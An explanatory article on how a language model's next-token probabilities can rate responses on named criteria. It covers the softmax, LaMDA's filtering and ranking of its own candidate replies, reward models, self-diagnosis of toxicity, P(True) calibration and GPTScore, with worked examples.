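# Using a language model's next-token probabilities to rate responses on named criteria

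## How a next-token probability can serve as a rating

A language model takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token, or small piece of text, is. Chatbots use these probabilities to write, but a program can also use them to rate existing text. The program gives the model a reply followed by the name of a quality, such as "sensible", and reads the probability that a favourable mark comes next. This probability is a number between 0 and 1 that the program can use to rank or filter replies.

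*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue system in which a single network wrote candidate replies and used its next-token probabilities to rate them on qualities such as sensibleness and safety. The ratings determined which reply the user saw. More commonly, developers train a second network, called a reward model, only to rate replies. Whether one network can do both jobs without a drawback depends on what its probabilities measure, which depends on where they come from.

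### Tokens, logits and the softmax

The small pieces, called tokens, are common words, fragments of rarer words, or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (LaMDA's held 32,000), and they do not always begin and end where a reader would expect. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on grading research articles, gives an example in which ChatGPT's answer, a score of three stars, is five tokens long: "Score", a colon, a space, "3", and a star fused with two line breaks. Only the fourth token contains the grade, so only the probabilities at that position are useful as a rating.

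At each position the network first produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are logits, and they can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, apply this formula to a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials add up to about 7.5, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

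Only the gaps between logits matter. Add 10 to all four and the probabilities stay where they were, because the extra factor cancels. This is convenient, since companies that host models often give out the logarithms of the probabilities and keep the logits to themselves. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the two differ only by a constant and lead to the same distribution. (The same paper ran into a harder limit. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so any rating missing from that list had to get an assumed value.)

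Developers can also sharpen or flatten the distribution by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities.

A language model generates text by picking a token from the distribution, appending it to the text, and running again on the longer text. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. The model can always pick the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. A rating needs neither, because the model computes the full distribution before a token is picked.

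### One reply, worked through

In an example from the LaMDA paper, the message "What's up?" gets the reply "not much.", which is followed by the word SENSIBLE. The quality this word names is the criterion. The rating prompt is the text that names the criterion and elicits a verdict, which here is that single word. LaMDA's developers trained the model to continue at this point with one of two rating tokens, "1" or "0".

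The model processes the whole string and produces a logit for every entry in its vocabulary. Suppose that "1" gets a logit of 4.0 and "0" gets 2.0, and that the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 3. (These figures are invented.) Then

$$P(\text{“1”}) = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{2}+3} \approx \frac{54.6}{65.0} \approx 0.84$$

while "0" gets 0.11, and the remaining 0.05 falls on tokens that are not ratings at all. Two more replies to the same message, again with invented logits and the same remainder of 3, make the use of the number clearer.

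| Reply to "What's up?" | Logit of "1" | Logit of "0" | Probability of "1" | Probability of "0" | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not much." | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.11 | "1" |
| "as always." | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.39 | "1" |
| "The Danube." | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 0.73 | "0" |

With greedy decoding, the model would write "1" for both "not much." and "as always.", so the two would tie even though their rating probabilities differ. Such ties are common. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had several judges (language models that rate text) score pairs of responses for which human preferences were known. On a scale from 1 to 9, the most probable rating from OpenAI's GPT-4o was the same for both responses in 17 percent of the pairs. Comparing the averages of the rating distributions on those tied pairs predicted the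 human preference with 72 percent accuracy, where guessing would get 50 percent, so the distributions held information that the single ratings left out.

If the model learned from labelled examples, the 0.84 has a fairly definite meaning. Training of this kind penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. Say that a share $q$ of replies which the model cannot tell apart carry the label "1", and the rest carry "0". If the model gives "1" the probability $p$ and "0" the remainder, the average penalty is

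$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. A well-trained model's 0.84 is therefore an estimate that about 84 in 100 such replies would get a "1" from the labelling process. That is different from a degree of sensibleness. A reply that every labeller finds just barely sensible can score close to 1.

Without such training, there is less reason to trust the number as a rating. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives the example of ending a prompt with "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. This works to the extent that the model's general training has made the right word more likely, and someone has to check that for each model and criterion. There is some evidence that such probabilities carry more information than a yes or no. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with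 Minimal Supervision* (2023) reports that the probability of "Yes" correlated well with the average verdict of several human raters, and proposes sending people only the examples where that probability is near 0.5.

A simple check is to add up the probability on the rating tokens. If most of the probability falls elsewhere, the model is not predicting a rating, and comparing "1" with "0" compares only the small share that remains. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which reads ratings from 1 to 6, discards any rating where the probabilities of the six digits sum to less than 0.20. Its prompts for models without instruction training also end in an extra space, because those models would otherwise produce the space first and the digit second, leaving almost no probability on the digits at the first position.

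When the check passes, researchers often divide the chosen rating token's probability by the combined probability of all the rating tokens, which turns the 0.84 above into 0.88. That figure is for a temperature of 1, and at 0.5 the same two logits give 0.98. With two rating tokens and this division, changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the replies, but it can change which replies pass a fixed cut-off. A developer who discards replies below 0.9 would drop "not much." at temperature 1 and keep it at 0.5.

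### The separate reward model

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard alternative. Developers take a language model and attach a linear head, which is a list of weights, one for each entry of the hidden state (the vector of numbers that the network computes from the text so far). The head multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the products, and the sum is the reward. To train the model, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links their choices to the rewards:

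$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training a reward model raises the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Rewards of 1.3 and 0.1 correspond to a 77 percent chance that a person prefers the first response, but so do rewards of 101.3 and 100.1. A single reward is therefore hard to interpret without another to compare it with, whereas the probability of "1" is on a fixed scale. A classifier can use the same kind of head as a reward model, but developers train it on labels for single responses ("unsafe" or not) and convert its output to a probability.

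The two approaches are closer than they look. As the definitions in Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, make plain, the logit of a token is itself a weighted sum of the hidden state $h$, with a row of weights $U$ belonging to that token. Divide the probability of "1" by the combined probability of "1" and "0", and the rest of the vocabulary cancels:

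$$\frac{P(\text{“1”})}{P(\text{“1”})+P(\text{“0”})} = \sigma\big(\langle U_{1}-U_{0},\,h\rangle\big)$$

The expression inside the brackets is a linear head that the model already acquired by learning to predict tokens. Replacing SENSIBLE with UNSAFE in the input changes the hidden state, so the same weights produce a rating on a different criterion. A standard reward model, by contrast, has one output, and its training data fixed what that output represents.

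Razin and colleagues mainly study the probability the model gives to *the response itself*, which is easy to confuse with the probability of a verdict placed after it. When used to measure quality, the response's probability is a likelihood score. They trained models whose reward was the logarithm of this probability, relative to a reference model, and found that the reward depended heavily on the particular tokens in a response. Raising the reward of one wording could leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. Models with a linear head handled paraphrases better, and the main conclusions about them also held for models trained to give the probability of "Yes" as the reward. The weakness of likelihood scores is therefore not a reason to reject ratings read from a verdict after the response.

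Dedicated reward models are still useful. According to Lambert, language models acting as judges tend to score lower than they do on benchmarks built for reward models.

### Weights, labels and authorship

"Without a separate reward model" means only that the rater has no weights of its own. The phrase doesn't specify whether human ratings were used to train the rater or whether the rater wrote the text it is rating. Discussions often conflate these three points, and the four cases below show why that causes problems.

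| Rater | Has its own weights? | Trained on human ratings for the task? | Wrote the text it rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA choosing its next reply | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model prompted to rate its own reply, with no training for it | No | No | Yes |
| A judge from another developer | Yes | Usually not | No |
| A standard reward model | Yes | Yes, mostly as comparisons | No |

LaMDA doesn't need a separate network to rate replies, but it still relies on human labour. Crowdworkers labelled replies for each criterion, and the model learned to predict their labels. LaMDA, in the table's first row, is therefore not proof that a model can rate itself without human labels.

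The "No" for the prompted model also needs qualifying. Most chat models have been trained on pairs of responses marked as accepted or rejected, usually by people, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. Human judgement has therefore shaped the model, even if nobody labelled any replies for the criterion at hand. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) uses such a model, Meta's Llama3-70B-Instruct, and compares its logits for "Yes" and "No" on whether a response follows a given rule. A judge from another developer, such as GPT-4o in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, depends on human labels in much the same way, but it adds a second set of weights that somebody has to run or pay for.

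Whether a model is rating its own writing depends more on what it is given to rate than on which model it is. Thoppilan and colleagues also used LaMDA's ratings to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its training corpus, which LaMDA had not written. The weights and labels were the same as before, but any bias towards its own writing had far less opportunity to affect the ratings. Conversely, GPT-4o is no longer an outside judge when some of the responses it rates are its own.

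### Measures of agreement with people

Researchers mostly use two kinds of correlation and one kind of accuracy to check whether a score tracks human judgement. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks, so it measures only how closely the two sets agree on the order of the items. If a model scores three replies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and people rate them 1, 2 and 3, the Spearman correlation is exactly 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.92.

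Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response people preferred gets the higher score. Razin et al. and Wang et al. both count a tie as half a success, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

None of the three measures tests whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Halving every score would leave all three unchanged. This is harmless when a system only picks the best of several replies, but LaMDA also discarded replies whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, so the absolute scores affected which replies users could see.

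## How LaMDA rated its own replies

Like LaMDA, Google's earlier chatbot Meena wrote several candidate replies and showed the user only one. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports that Meena sampled 20 replies and kept the one with the highest likelihood score. Compared with sampling a single reply, this added about ten points to the average of two human ratings, sensibleness and specificity. Raising the number of candidates from 20 to 400, however, made sensibleness worse.

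The most probable reply is often not a good one. When Meena used beam search, a method that looks for highly probable text, instead of sampling, its top answer to "Why do you like the ocean?" was "Why don't you like the ocean?" Meena also needed a classifier to remove potentially toxic candidate replies. LaMDA's developers, several of whom had worked on Meena, replaced both the likelihood score and the classifier with ratings from LaMDA's own network.

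### The training format

Google first trained LaMDA to predict the next token in 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text. Thoppilan and colleagues then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on examples of writing replies and examples of rating them. The paper illustrates both with the "What's up?" exchange.

| Training example | Purpose | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| What's up? RESPONSE not much. | Writing | "not much." |
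| What's up? RESPONSE not much. SENSIBLE 1 | Rating | "1" |
| What's up? RESPONSE not much. INTERESTING 0 | Rating | "0" |
| What's up? RESPONSE not much. UNSAFE 0 | Rating | "0" |

A rating example has five parts in a fixed order: the context (the conversation so far), a sentinel (here the word RESPONSE, which marks where the reply begins), the response, the name of the criterion, and the rating. Because UNSAFE names a fault, the desirable rating for it is "0", so the probability of a safe reply is the probability of "0" after UNSAFE.

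In ordinary language-model training, every token adds a penalty to the total, or loss. For the rating examples, Thoppilan and colleagues counted only the penalty on the rating:

$$L=-\log P(\text{rating}\mid\text{context, sentinel, response, criterion})$$

The paper gives no reason for computing the loss only on the rating, but including the other tokens would cause problems. Many of the labelled replies are bad, and a model trained to predict their words would learn to write more bad replies. Each reply also appears in a separate example for every criterion, so its words would be counted several times. In an example of 30 tokens, the rating would contribute only one of the 30 terms in the loss. The model also doesn't need to predict the criterion's name, because the program always supplies it.

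Even with this restriction, learning to rate can change how the model writes. The penalty comes from one token, but reducing it changes weights throughout the network, which the model also uses to write.

### Four criteria

Sensibleness and specificity come from the evaluation of Meena. Thoppilan and colleagues added interestingness and safety, and defined the four as follows:

- A *sensible* reply makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. The instructions told crowdworkers to reject a reply that seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, and also to reject it if they were in doubt.
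- A *specific* reply belongs to this conversation and would not fit dozens of others. If someone mentions loving tennis, "That's nice" fails, while a remark about Roger Federer passes.
- An *interesting* reply is likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity. Insightful, unexpected and witty replies also count.
- A *safe* reply breaks none of the rules that Google's researchers drew up against harm, unjust treatment of people, and misinformation or divisive opinions. The rules reach further than the word "safe" suggests, since they also exclude investment advice, medical advice and support for a political candidate.

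(A fifth measure, groundedness, concerns whether known sources support a reply's factual claims. LaMDA pursued it mainly by learning to use a search tool, and the ranking rule below leaves it out.)

The paper calls the first three criteria together quality. They are separate because a chatbot can do well on one of them while being useless. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers rated 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a real conversational model. A system that ranked candidates on sensibleness alone could prefer GenericBot's answers. But crowdworkers rated 39 percent of DialoGPT's replies specific and none of GenericBot's. Averaging the two criteria gives DialoGPT 51 percent and GenericBot 35 percent.

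Similarly, a reply can be sensible and specific but hardly worth reading. Thoppilan and colleagues motivate the interestingness criterion with the example of a chatbot that is asked how to throw a ball and answers that you first pick it up and then throw it. A reply can also meet all three quality criteria and still be dangerous, so safety has its own rating.

### Where the labels came from

To produce the quality labels, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each lasting 14 to 30 turns. Five other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each criterion. A reply met a criterion if at least three of the five said "yes".

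The paper gives the size of this dataset as 121,000 turns in its main text but 61,000 in its summary table, and does not explain the difference. The smaller figure averages fewer than ten turns per conversation, but each conversation had at least 14, so it cannot include every turn. It may count only LaMDA's replies, which were the turns that needed labels. This is a guess, but the safety data seem to follow the same convention, because their 48,000 turns match the number of LaMDA replies that people labelled.

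A majority vote hides some disagreement, so the model's probability can differ from the share of raters who would call a reply sensible. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 70 percent chance of calling a reply sensible. At least three of them will do so about 84 percent of the time. A model that had learned the labels perfectly would therefore give the reply a probability of 0.84, even though three raters in ten would object to it. Disagreement on that scale is realistic. When Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge Meena's replies, agreement averaged 76 percent for sensibleness and 66 percent for specificity.

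The safety labels came from another 8,000 conversations. Crowdworkers chatted normally in some, raised sensitive topics in others, and tried to provoke LaMDA into breaking the rules in the rest. Three people checked each reply, and it counted as safe if, for each safety objective, at least two of them found no violation. By this rule, 41,810 of the 48,348 labelled replies were safe, or about 86 percent.

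The rule is more lenient than it sounds, because it counts votes separately for each objective. If one rater objects to harm, another to bias and the third to misinformation, each objective still has two votes in the reply's favour, so the reply is labelled "safe" even though all three raters found a violation.

Crowdworkers also seem to be more permissive than specialists on this kind of material. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected new ratings of 350 conversations from the LaMDA safety corpus, using a large and varied group with 104 raters left after quality checks. The crowd's majority verdict differed from that of Google's in-house safety experts in 34 percent of the conversations. In 30 percent of the conversations, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in the other 4 percent it was the reverse.

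These figures don't give an error rate for LaMDA's own labels, because they come from different raters and from a sample chosen to contain roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations, many of them adversarial. They do show that a model could predict a crowd's verdicts perfectly and still pass much of what an expert would judge unsafe. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they made only limited efforts to compare their crowdworkers with experts and did not study patterns of disagreement.

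### From four ratings to one reply

During a conversation, LaMDA first writes several candidate replies. The program then reads a rating for each candidate on all four criteria, which requires only a few more tokens per rating because the model has already processed the rest. Any candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold drops out, and the program ranks the others by

$$3P(\text{sensible})+P(\text{specific})+P(\text{interesting})$$

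The candidate with the highest total becomes LaMDA's reply. Thoppilan and colleagues chose the weight of 3 because it worked well across their measures. They give no value for the safety threshold.

If the probabilities are accurate, the sum is the number of points a reply would earn on average from the crowdworkers' labels. If a crowdworker did not find a reply sensible, the researchers recorded "no" for specificity and interestingness without asking. If the reply was sensible but not specific, they recorded "no" for interestingness. Every reply labelled interesting is therefore also labelled specific, and every reply labelled specific is also labelled sensible. Under the weights above, a reply earns 0 points if it isn't sensible, 3 if it is only sensible, 4 if it is also specific, and 5 if it is all three.

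The extra weight on sensibleness makes LaMDA noticeably less likely to choose a reply that might not make sense. A bland reply that is certain to make sense scores 3. A more adventurous reply that has probability $q$ of making sense, and is specific and interesting if it does, scores $5q$, so it beats the bland one only if $q$ is above 0.6. If the three criteria had equal weights, the scores would be 1 and $3q$, and the adventurous reply would win whenever $q$ was above one third.

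In an invented example, a user asks, "How do I light a campfire when the wood is wet?", and the program requires each reply to have a predicted safety of at least 0.80.

| Candidate reply | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Quality score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Splash petrol on it. It'll go up like a dragon." | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 4.35 | Removed |
| "Split the logs. The wood inside is usually dry." | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 4.12 | Chosen |
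| "That can be tricky." | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 2.93 | Second |
| "Ask the river to dry it." | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 1.10 | Third |

The petrol reply has the highest quality score, at $3(0.94)+0.93+0.60=4.35$, but the program removes it before ranking. The advice to split the logs ranks first, with 4.12.

Adding safety to the sum as a fourth term would protect users less than a threshold does. Suppose LaMDA had not produced the advice about splitting logs. With a weight of 1 on safety, the petrol reply would total 4.47 and "That can be tricky." would total 3.92, so the user would get the dangerous answer. A threshold doesn't let high quality make up for low safety. However, it sometimes gives the user a dull reply, and the result depends on where the developers set it. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that different applications could use different thresholds.

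The safety rating is coarser because it combines objections to violence, slurs, medical advice and much else in a single score. A developer could not be strict about slurs and relaxed about medical advice by moving the threshold. The paper names this as a key limitation.

Bard, the chatbot Google later offered to the public, initially ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, according to Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*. Google's *An overview of Bard* describes a process similar to LaMDA's, in which the system drafts several responses, checks them against safety parameters and re-ranks those that pass by quality. This doesn't establish that Bard's scores came from next-token probabilities, since a separate classifier could have produced them.

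### Rating the training data

LaMDA's developers also used the ratings to improve the replies the model wrote, since choosing among candidates only helps if at least one is good. They had LaMDA rate 2.5 million turns of training dialogue on the four criteria, kept 800,000 of them, and trained the model to write the replies in this smaller set. In Google's announcement of the system, Thoppilan and colleagues explain that the purpose was to increase "the density of high-quality response candidates".

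A related method, rejection sampling, has since become common. As Lambert describes it, developers generate new responses with the current model, score them with a trained reward model, and fine-tune on the best. In LaMDA's version, the model itself scored existing dialogue.

LaMDA learned from crowdworkers' judgments of tens of thousands of replies, then rated 2.5 million turns that no crowdworker had judged. Any systematic mistake in the human labels, such as the leniency about safety described above, could therefore affect which turns were chosen as training data, and in turn what LaMDA wrote.

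### What improved, and what caused it

Thoppilan and colleagues had people judge replies from the largest model, which has 137 billion weights, before and after the fine-tuning for quality and safety. The quality test used 1,477 short conversations from the Meena project. The safety test used 1,458 turns from adversarial conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. The figures are percentages of replies that met each criterion.

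| Criterion | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 80.2 | 92.8 | +12.6 |
| Specificity | 49.8 | 77.1 | +27.3 |
| Interestingness | 15.8 | 23.2 | +7.4 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 94.6 | +6.6 |

The improvement in safety is larger than it looks, because the share of unsafe replies fell by more than half, from 12 to 5.4 percent. Interestingness stayed low in absolute terms, but replies written by crowdworkers did no better on it. (The paper cautions that these people had little incentive to be interesting.)

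Making the model bigger helped much less. Without fine-tuning, going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised safety from 84.8 to 88 percent and sensibleness from 76.6 to 80.2 percent. A 2-billion-parameter LaMDA with all of its fine-tuning, including the training to use a search tool, scored higher on all four criteria than the 137-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

So the procedure as a whole worked well. It is much harder to say how much of the gain came from using the ratings to choose replies, because the model's writing had changed as well. Separating the two effects would take four systems, and the paper has results for two of them. For sensibleness, the comparison looks like this:

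| Model that writes the candidates | Likelihood score picks the reply | Criterion ratings pick the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.2 | No result |
| After fine-tuning | No result | 92.8 |

It would have helped to have the fine-tuned model rate the original model's candidates, or to rank the fine-tuned model's candidates by likelihood, as before. Without either result, the 12.6 points could come mostly from better selection, mostly from better candidates, or from a mix of both.

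The "before" model sampled 16 candidate replies and chose one by likelihood and length. Meena gained about ten points from a similar step, so LaMDA's baseline probably already had some of the benefit of selection. The comparison therefore can't show what the ratings would add to a system that uses the first reply it generates.

Retraining on the 800,000 turns could have improved the writing for two reasons. The ratings had removed poor replies, and the turns were all dialogue, whereas about half of the original training data was encyclopedia articles, code and other web text. Training on unfiltered dialogue might have produced part of the same gain, in which case the ratings contributed less than the results suggest. Retraining a model on 800,000 randomly chosen turns of dialogue would have helped test this.

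Selecting among a model's answers can make a large difference even when the model itself stays the same. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this with a question-answering system that browses the web. People compared the model's ordinary answers with the best of 64, as chosen by a reward model, and preferred the selected answers 68 percent of the time. Selection therefore plausibly contributed to LaMDA's gains, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because the WebGPT system used a separate reward model and answered questions instead of making conversation.

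A more direct approach would be to compare LaMDA's ratings with human labels on replies it had not trained on, but Thoppilan and colleagues don't report the ratings' accuracy or their correlation with human judgement on any of the four criteria. In the evaluation, people judged only LaMDA's final replies.

People's judgements of the final replies reveal some errors in LaMDA's ratings. If the safety filter worked as described, the 5.4 percent of replies that people found unsafe had all received a passing score from LaMDA. But there is no way to tell how many unsafe candidates the filter removed, or how many harmless ones. A simple accuracy figure would not have shown this either, because about 86 percent of the labelled safety replies were safe. A model that rated every reply as safe would have agreed with the crowdworkers that often without identifying a single unsafe reply.

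## Rating on a criterion the model was not trained to rate

A meaningless string of letters could probably have replaced SENSIBLE in LaMDA's rating prompt, because the model learned from human labels which rating should follow it. Without labelled replies, a model can interpret the rating prompt only by the ordinary meaning of its words.

Training a model only to predict text can be enough for it to rate a criterion such as whether a sentence is a threat. Web text contains many threats that someone later calls threats, and many questions followed by "Yes" or "No". When a prompt asks whether a sentence is a threat, a network that predicts such text well will tend to give "Yes" a higher probability if the sentence is threatening than if it is harmless, provided the prompt resembles text in which the question would get an honest answer.

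### Self-diagnosis

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested this on models with no training as raters. They called the procedure self-diagnosis. To check whether the sentence "I'm going to hunt you down!" contains a threat, the program does the following:

1. It puts the sentence in quotation marks.
2. It adds a line with the question "Does the above text contain a threat?"
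3. It ends the prompt with "Answer:", so that a verdict is the natural next token.
4. It reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and divides the first by the sum of the two.

$$P(\text{threat}\mid x)=\frac{P(\text{“Yes”}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{“Yes”}\mid\text{prompt})+P(\text{“No”}\mid\text{prompt})}$$

Here $x$ is the sentence, and the result is its yes-probability. To rate the sentence on another criterion, the program replaces "a threat" with a phrase such as "sexually explicit language".

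Schick and colleagues took their test sentences from a collection written by OpenAI's GPT2 models. The reference ratings came from Perspective API, an automated service that scores text for toxicity and related faults. For each of six criteria, they used the 10,000 sentences with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They labelled a sentence as having the fault if the service gave it a probability above 50 percent.

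The smallest GPT2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any criterion. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7 percent accuracy and a Pearson correlation of 0.51 with the service's scores. The largest model tested, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, reached 87.3 percent and 0.74. These models are now obsolete, but the results were early evidence that a model could detect a fault from a plain description of it, without training on labelled examples.

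"Self-diagnosis" is a poor name for the best result, since T5 was rating sentences that GPT2 had written. The accuracy figures also depended on labels, because Schick and colleagues used 2,000 labelled examples to choose the yes-probability that counted as a "yes", instead of assuming a cut-off of 0.5. This matters if a model leans towards one answer regardless of the text. The correlations needed no cut-off. Taking only the two ends of the range left out the unclear cases, which are normally the hardest to classify, so results on ordinary text would probably be lower.

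A bigger problem is that the yardstick was another machine. Schick and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.65 between Perspective API's toxicity scores and human annotations, measured on a small sample. GPT2-XL's correlation with Perspective API on toxicity was 0.64. It is tempting to conclude that GPT2-XL was about as good as the service, but the two figures don't establish that. If $a$ and $b$ are the correlations of one measure with two others, the correlation between those two can lie anywhere in the range

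$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For 0.65 and 0.64, that range is about −0.17 to almost 1. Even if both figures came from the same sentences, GPT2-XL's ratings could have agreed with people's very well or not at all. The model may have learned what people find toxic, or it may have relied on the same surface cues as the service, such as swear words.

Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023) later repeated the experiment in *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2* and got weaker results. They ran GPT2-XL on the same six criteria plus insults and political bias, and got an average accuracy of 65.8 percent and a correlation of 0.35. For the six original criteria alone, the averages were 65.2 percent and 0.33. They attribute the drop to newer sentences in the dataset that GPT-3 had written. The weakest criterion was attacks on someone's identity, with a correlation of 0.15.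 Their printed description of that criterion begins with a stray "contain", so if they pasted it into the template unchanged, the question would have read "Does the above text contain contain negative or hateful language…"

### How much the wording matters

Schick and colleagues also varied the prompt, one part at a time, and measured how the average accuracy changed.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
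| "yes"/"no" or "true"/"false" in place of "Yes"/"No" | Similar results, with the original pair slightly better for larger models |
| No quotation marks around the text | A slight drop |
| No "Question:" and "Answer:" | A severe drop for almost every model |
| Other wordings of the question | Little effect |
| "toxic language" with no definition | Chance level for the smaller models, reasonable results for the larger ones |

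The words "Question:" and "Answer:" are probably there to make "Yes" or "No" a plausible next token, since they carry no information about toxicity. Without them, the program is comparing two improbable continuations.

The last row comes closest to testing how well a bare name works. The smaller models evidently hadn't learned what "toxic" means when applied to language, so they needed the definition. With GPT2-XL, the wording of the definition made little difference. Both T5 models did better with Perspective API's own definition than with "offensive, abusive or hateful language" or no definition, as expected, since the labels came from Perspective API. A definition that more exactly describes what the labels measure can improve agreement with them, but the ratings may not be any closer to what a developer wants.

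Much newer models can still be sensitive to wording. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 11 LLM judges score essays using a rubric (the written description of what to rate) and a paraphrase of it, then ranked the judges from most lenient to harshest under each version. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.89 for Portuguese essays but only 0.56 for English essays. A judge that is lenient under one wording may therefore not be lenient under another.

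### When the criterion is truth

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested self-ratings on trivia questions, whose answers are usually right or wrong, whereas toxicity is partly a matter of opinion. They gave Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score, which they call P(True), is the probability of "(A)".

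The first experiment used answers from multiple-choice tests, which the models had not written. The largest model was well calibrated. For example, about 70 percent of the answers it gave a probability of 0.7 were correct. It was overconfident only near 0 and 1.

The model was worse at rating its own answers. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them. In line with this, models of every size were better at sorting the answers of smaller models into right and wrong.

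One of the two prompt changes that helped was showing the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them. If someone asks for the third president of the United States and the five answers include "Thomas Jefferson" twice and "James Monroe" once, the model can compare Monroe with the alternatives. Showing the five answers improved results on all the short-answer tasks, but it helped less with code and with written solutions to maths problems.

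The other change was to put 20 worked examples, with their correct verdicts, before the question. This mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. It also requires labels, because someone has to know which of the 20 answers are correct, even though the model isn't trained to rate answers. Only the zero-shot version of P(True), which has no worked examples in the prompt, needs no labels for the task, and it had the poorest calibration.

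Even so, the scores were useful for selecting answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and the gap was larger for larger models.

### The probability of a verdict and the probability of the response

Self-diagnosis and P(True) both place the verdict after the response and read its probability. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, reversed the order. Their prompt names the criterion first, as an instruction such as "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text", and the score comes from the probability of the response that follows:

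$$\text{GPTScore}(h)=\sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t\log P(h_t\mid h_{<t},\,T)$$

Here $h_t$ is the response's token at position $t$, $h_{<t}$ is all the response tokens before it, $m$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $T$ is the prompt, which contains the task, the criterion and any source text. Fu and colleagues gave every token the same weight $w_t$. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so summing them tends to penalise long responses. Setting each weight to $1/m$ averages them instead, which removes most of that penalty.

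GPTScore rates a response by its likelihood and uses no rating token. It is based on the assumption that a model prompted to write a fluent summary will assign higher probability to fluent summaries than to clumsy ones. But a response can also be probable for reasons unrelated to the criterion. Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore with 19 models on 22 criteria and found that adding a definition of the criterion to the prompt could make the scores more reliable.

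Bayes' rule shows how large this problem can be. Let $r$ be the response, $c$ the criterion and "good" the favourable rating, with every probability also depending on the conversation so far. Then

$$P(\text{good}\mid r,c)=\frac{P(r\mid\text{good},c)\;P(\text{good}\mid c)}{P(r\mid c)}$$

The left side is what a rating token estimates, and $P(r\mid\text{good},c)$ is what GPTScore tries to estimate. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

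$$\log P(r\mid\text{good},c)=\log P(\text{good}\mid r,c)+\log P(r\mid c)-\log P(\text{good}\mid c)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given message, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The likelihood score therefore ranks responses by their rating plus how common they are. Commonness can vary by a factor of millions between two sentences, while ratings rarely differ by more than a factor of 100.

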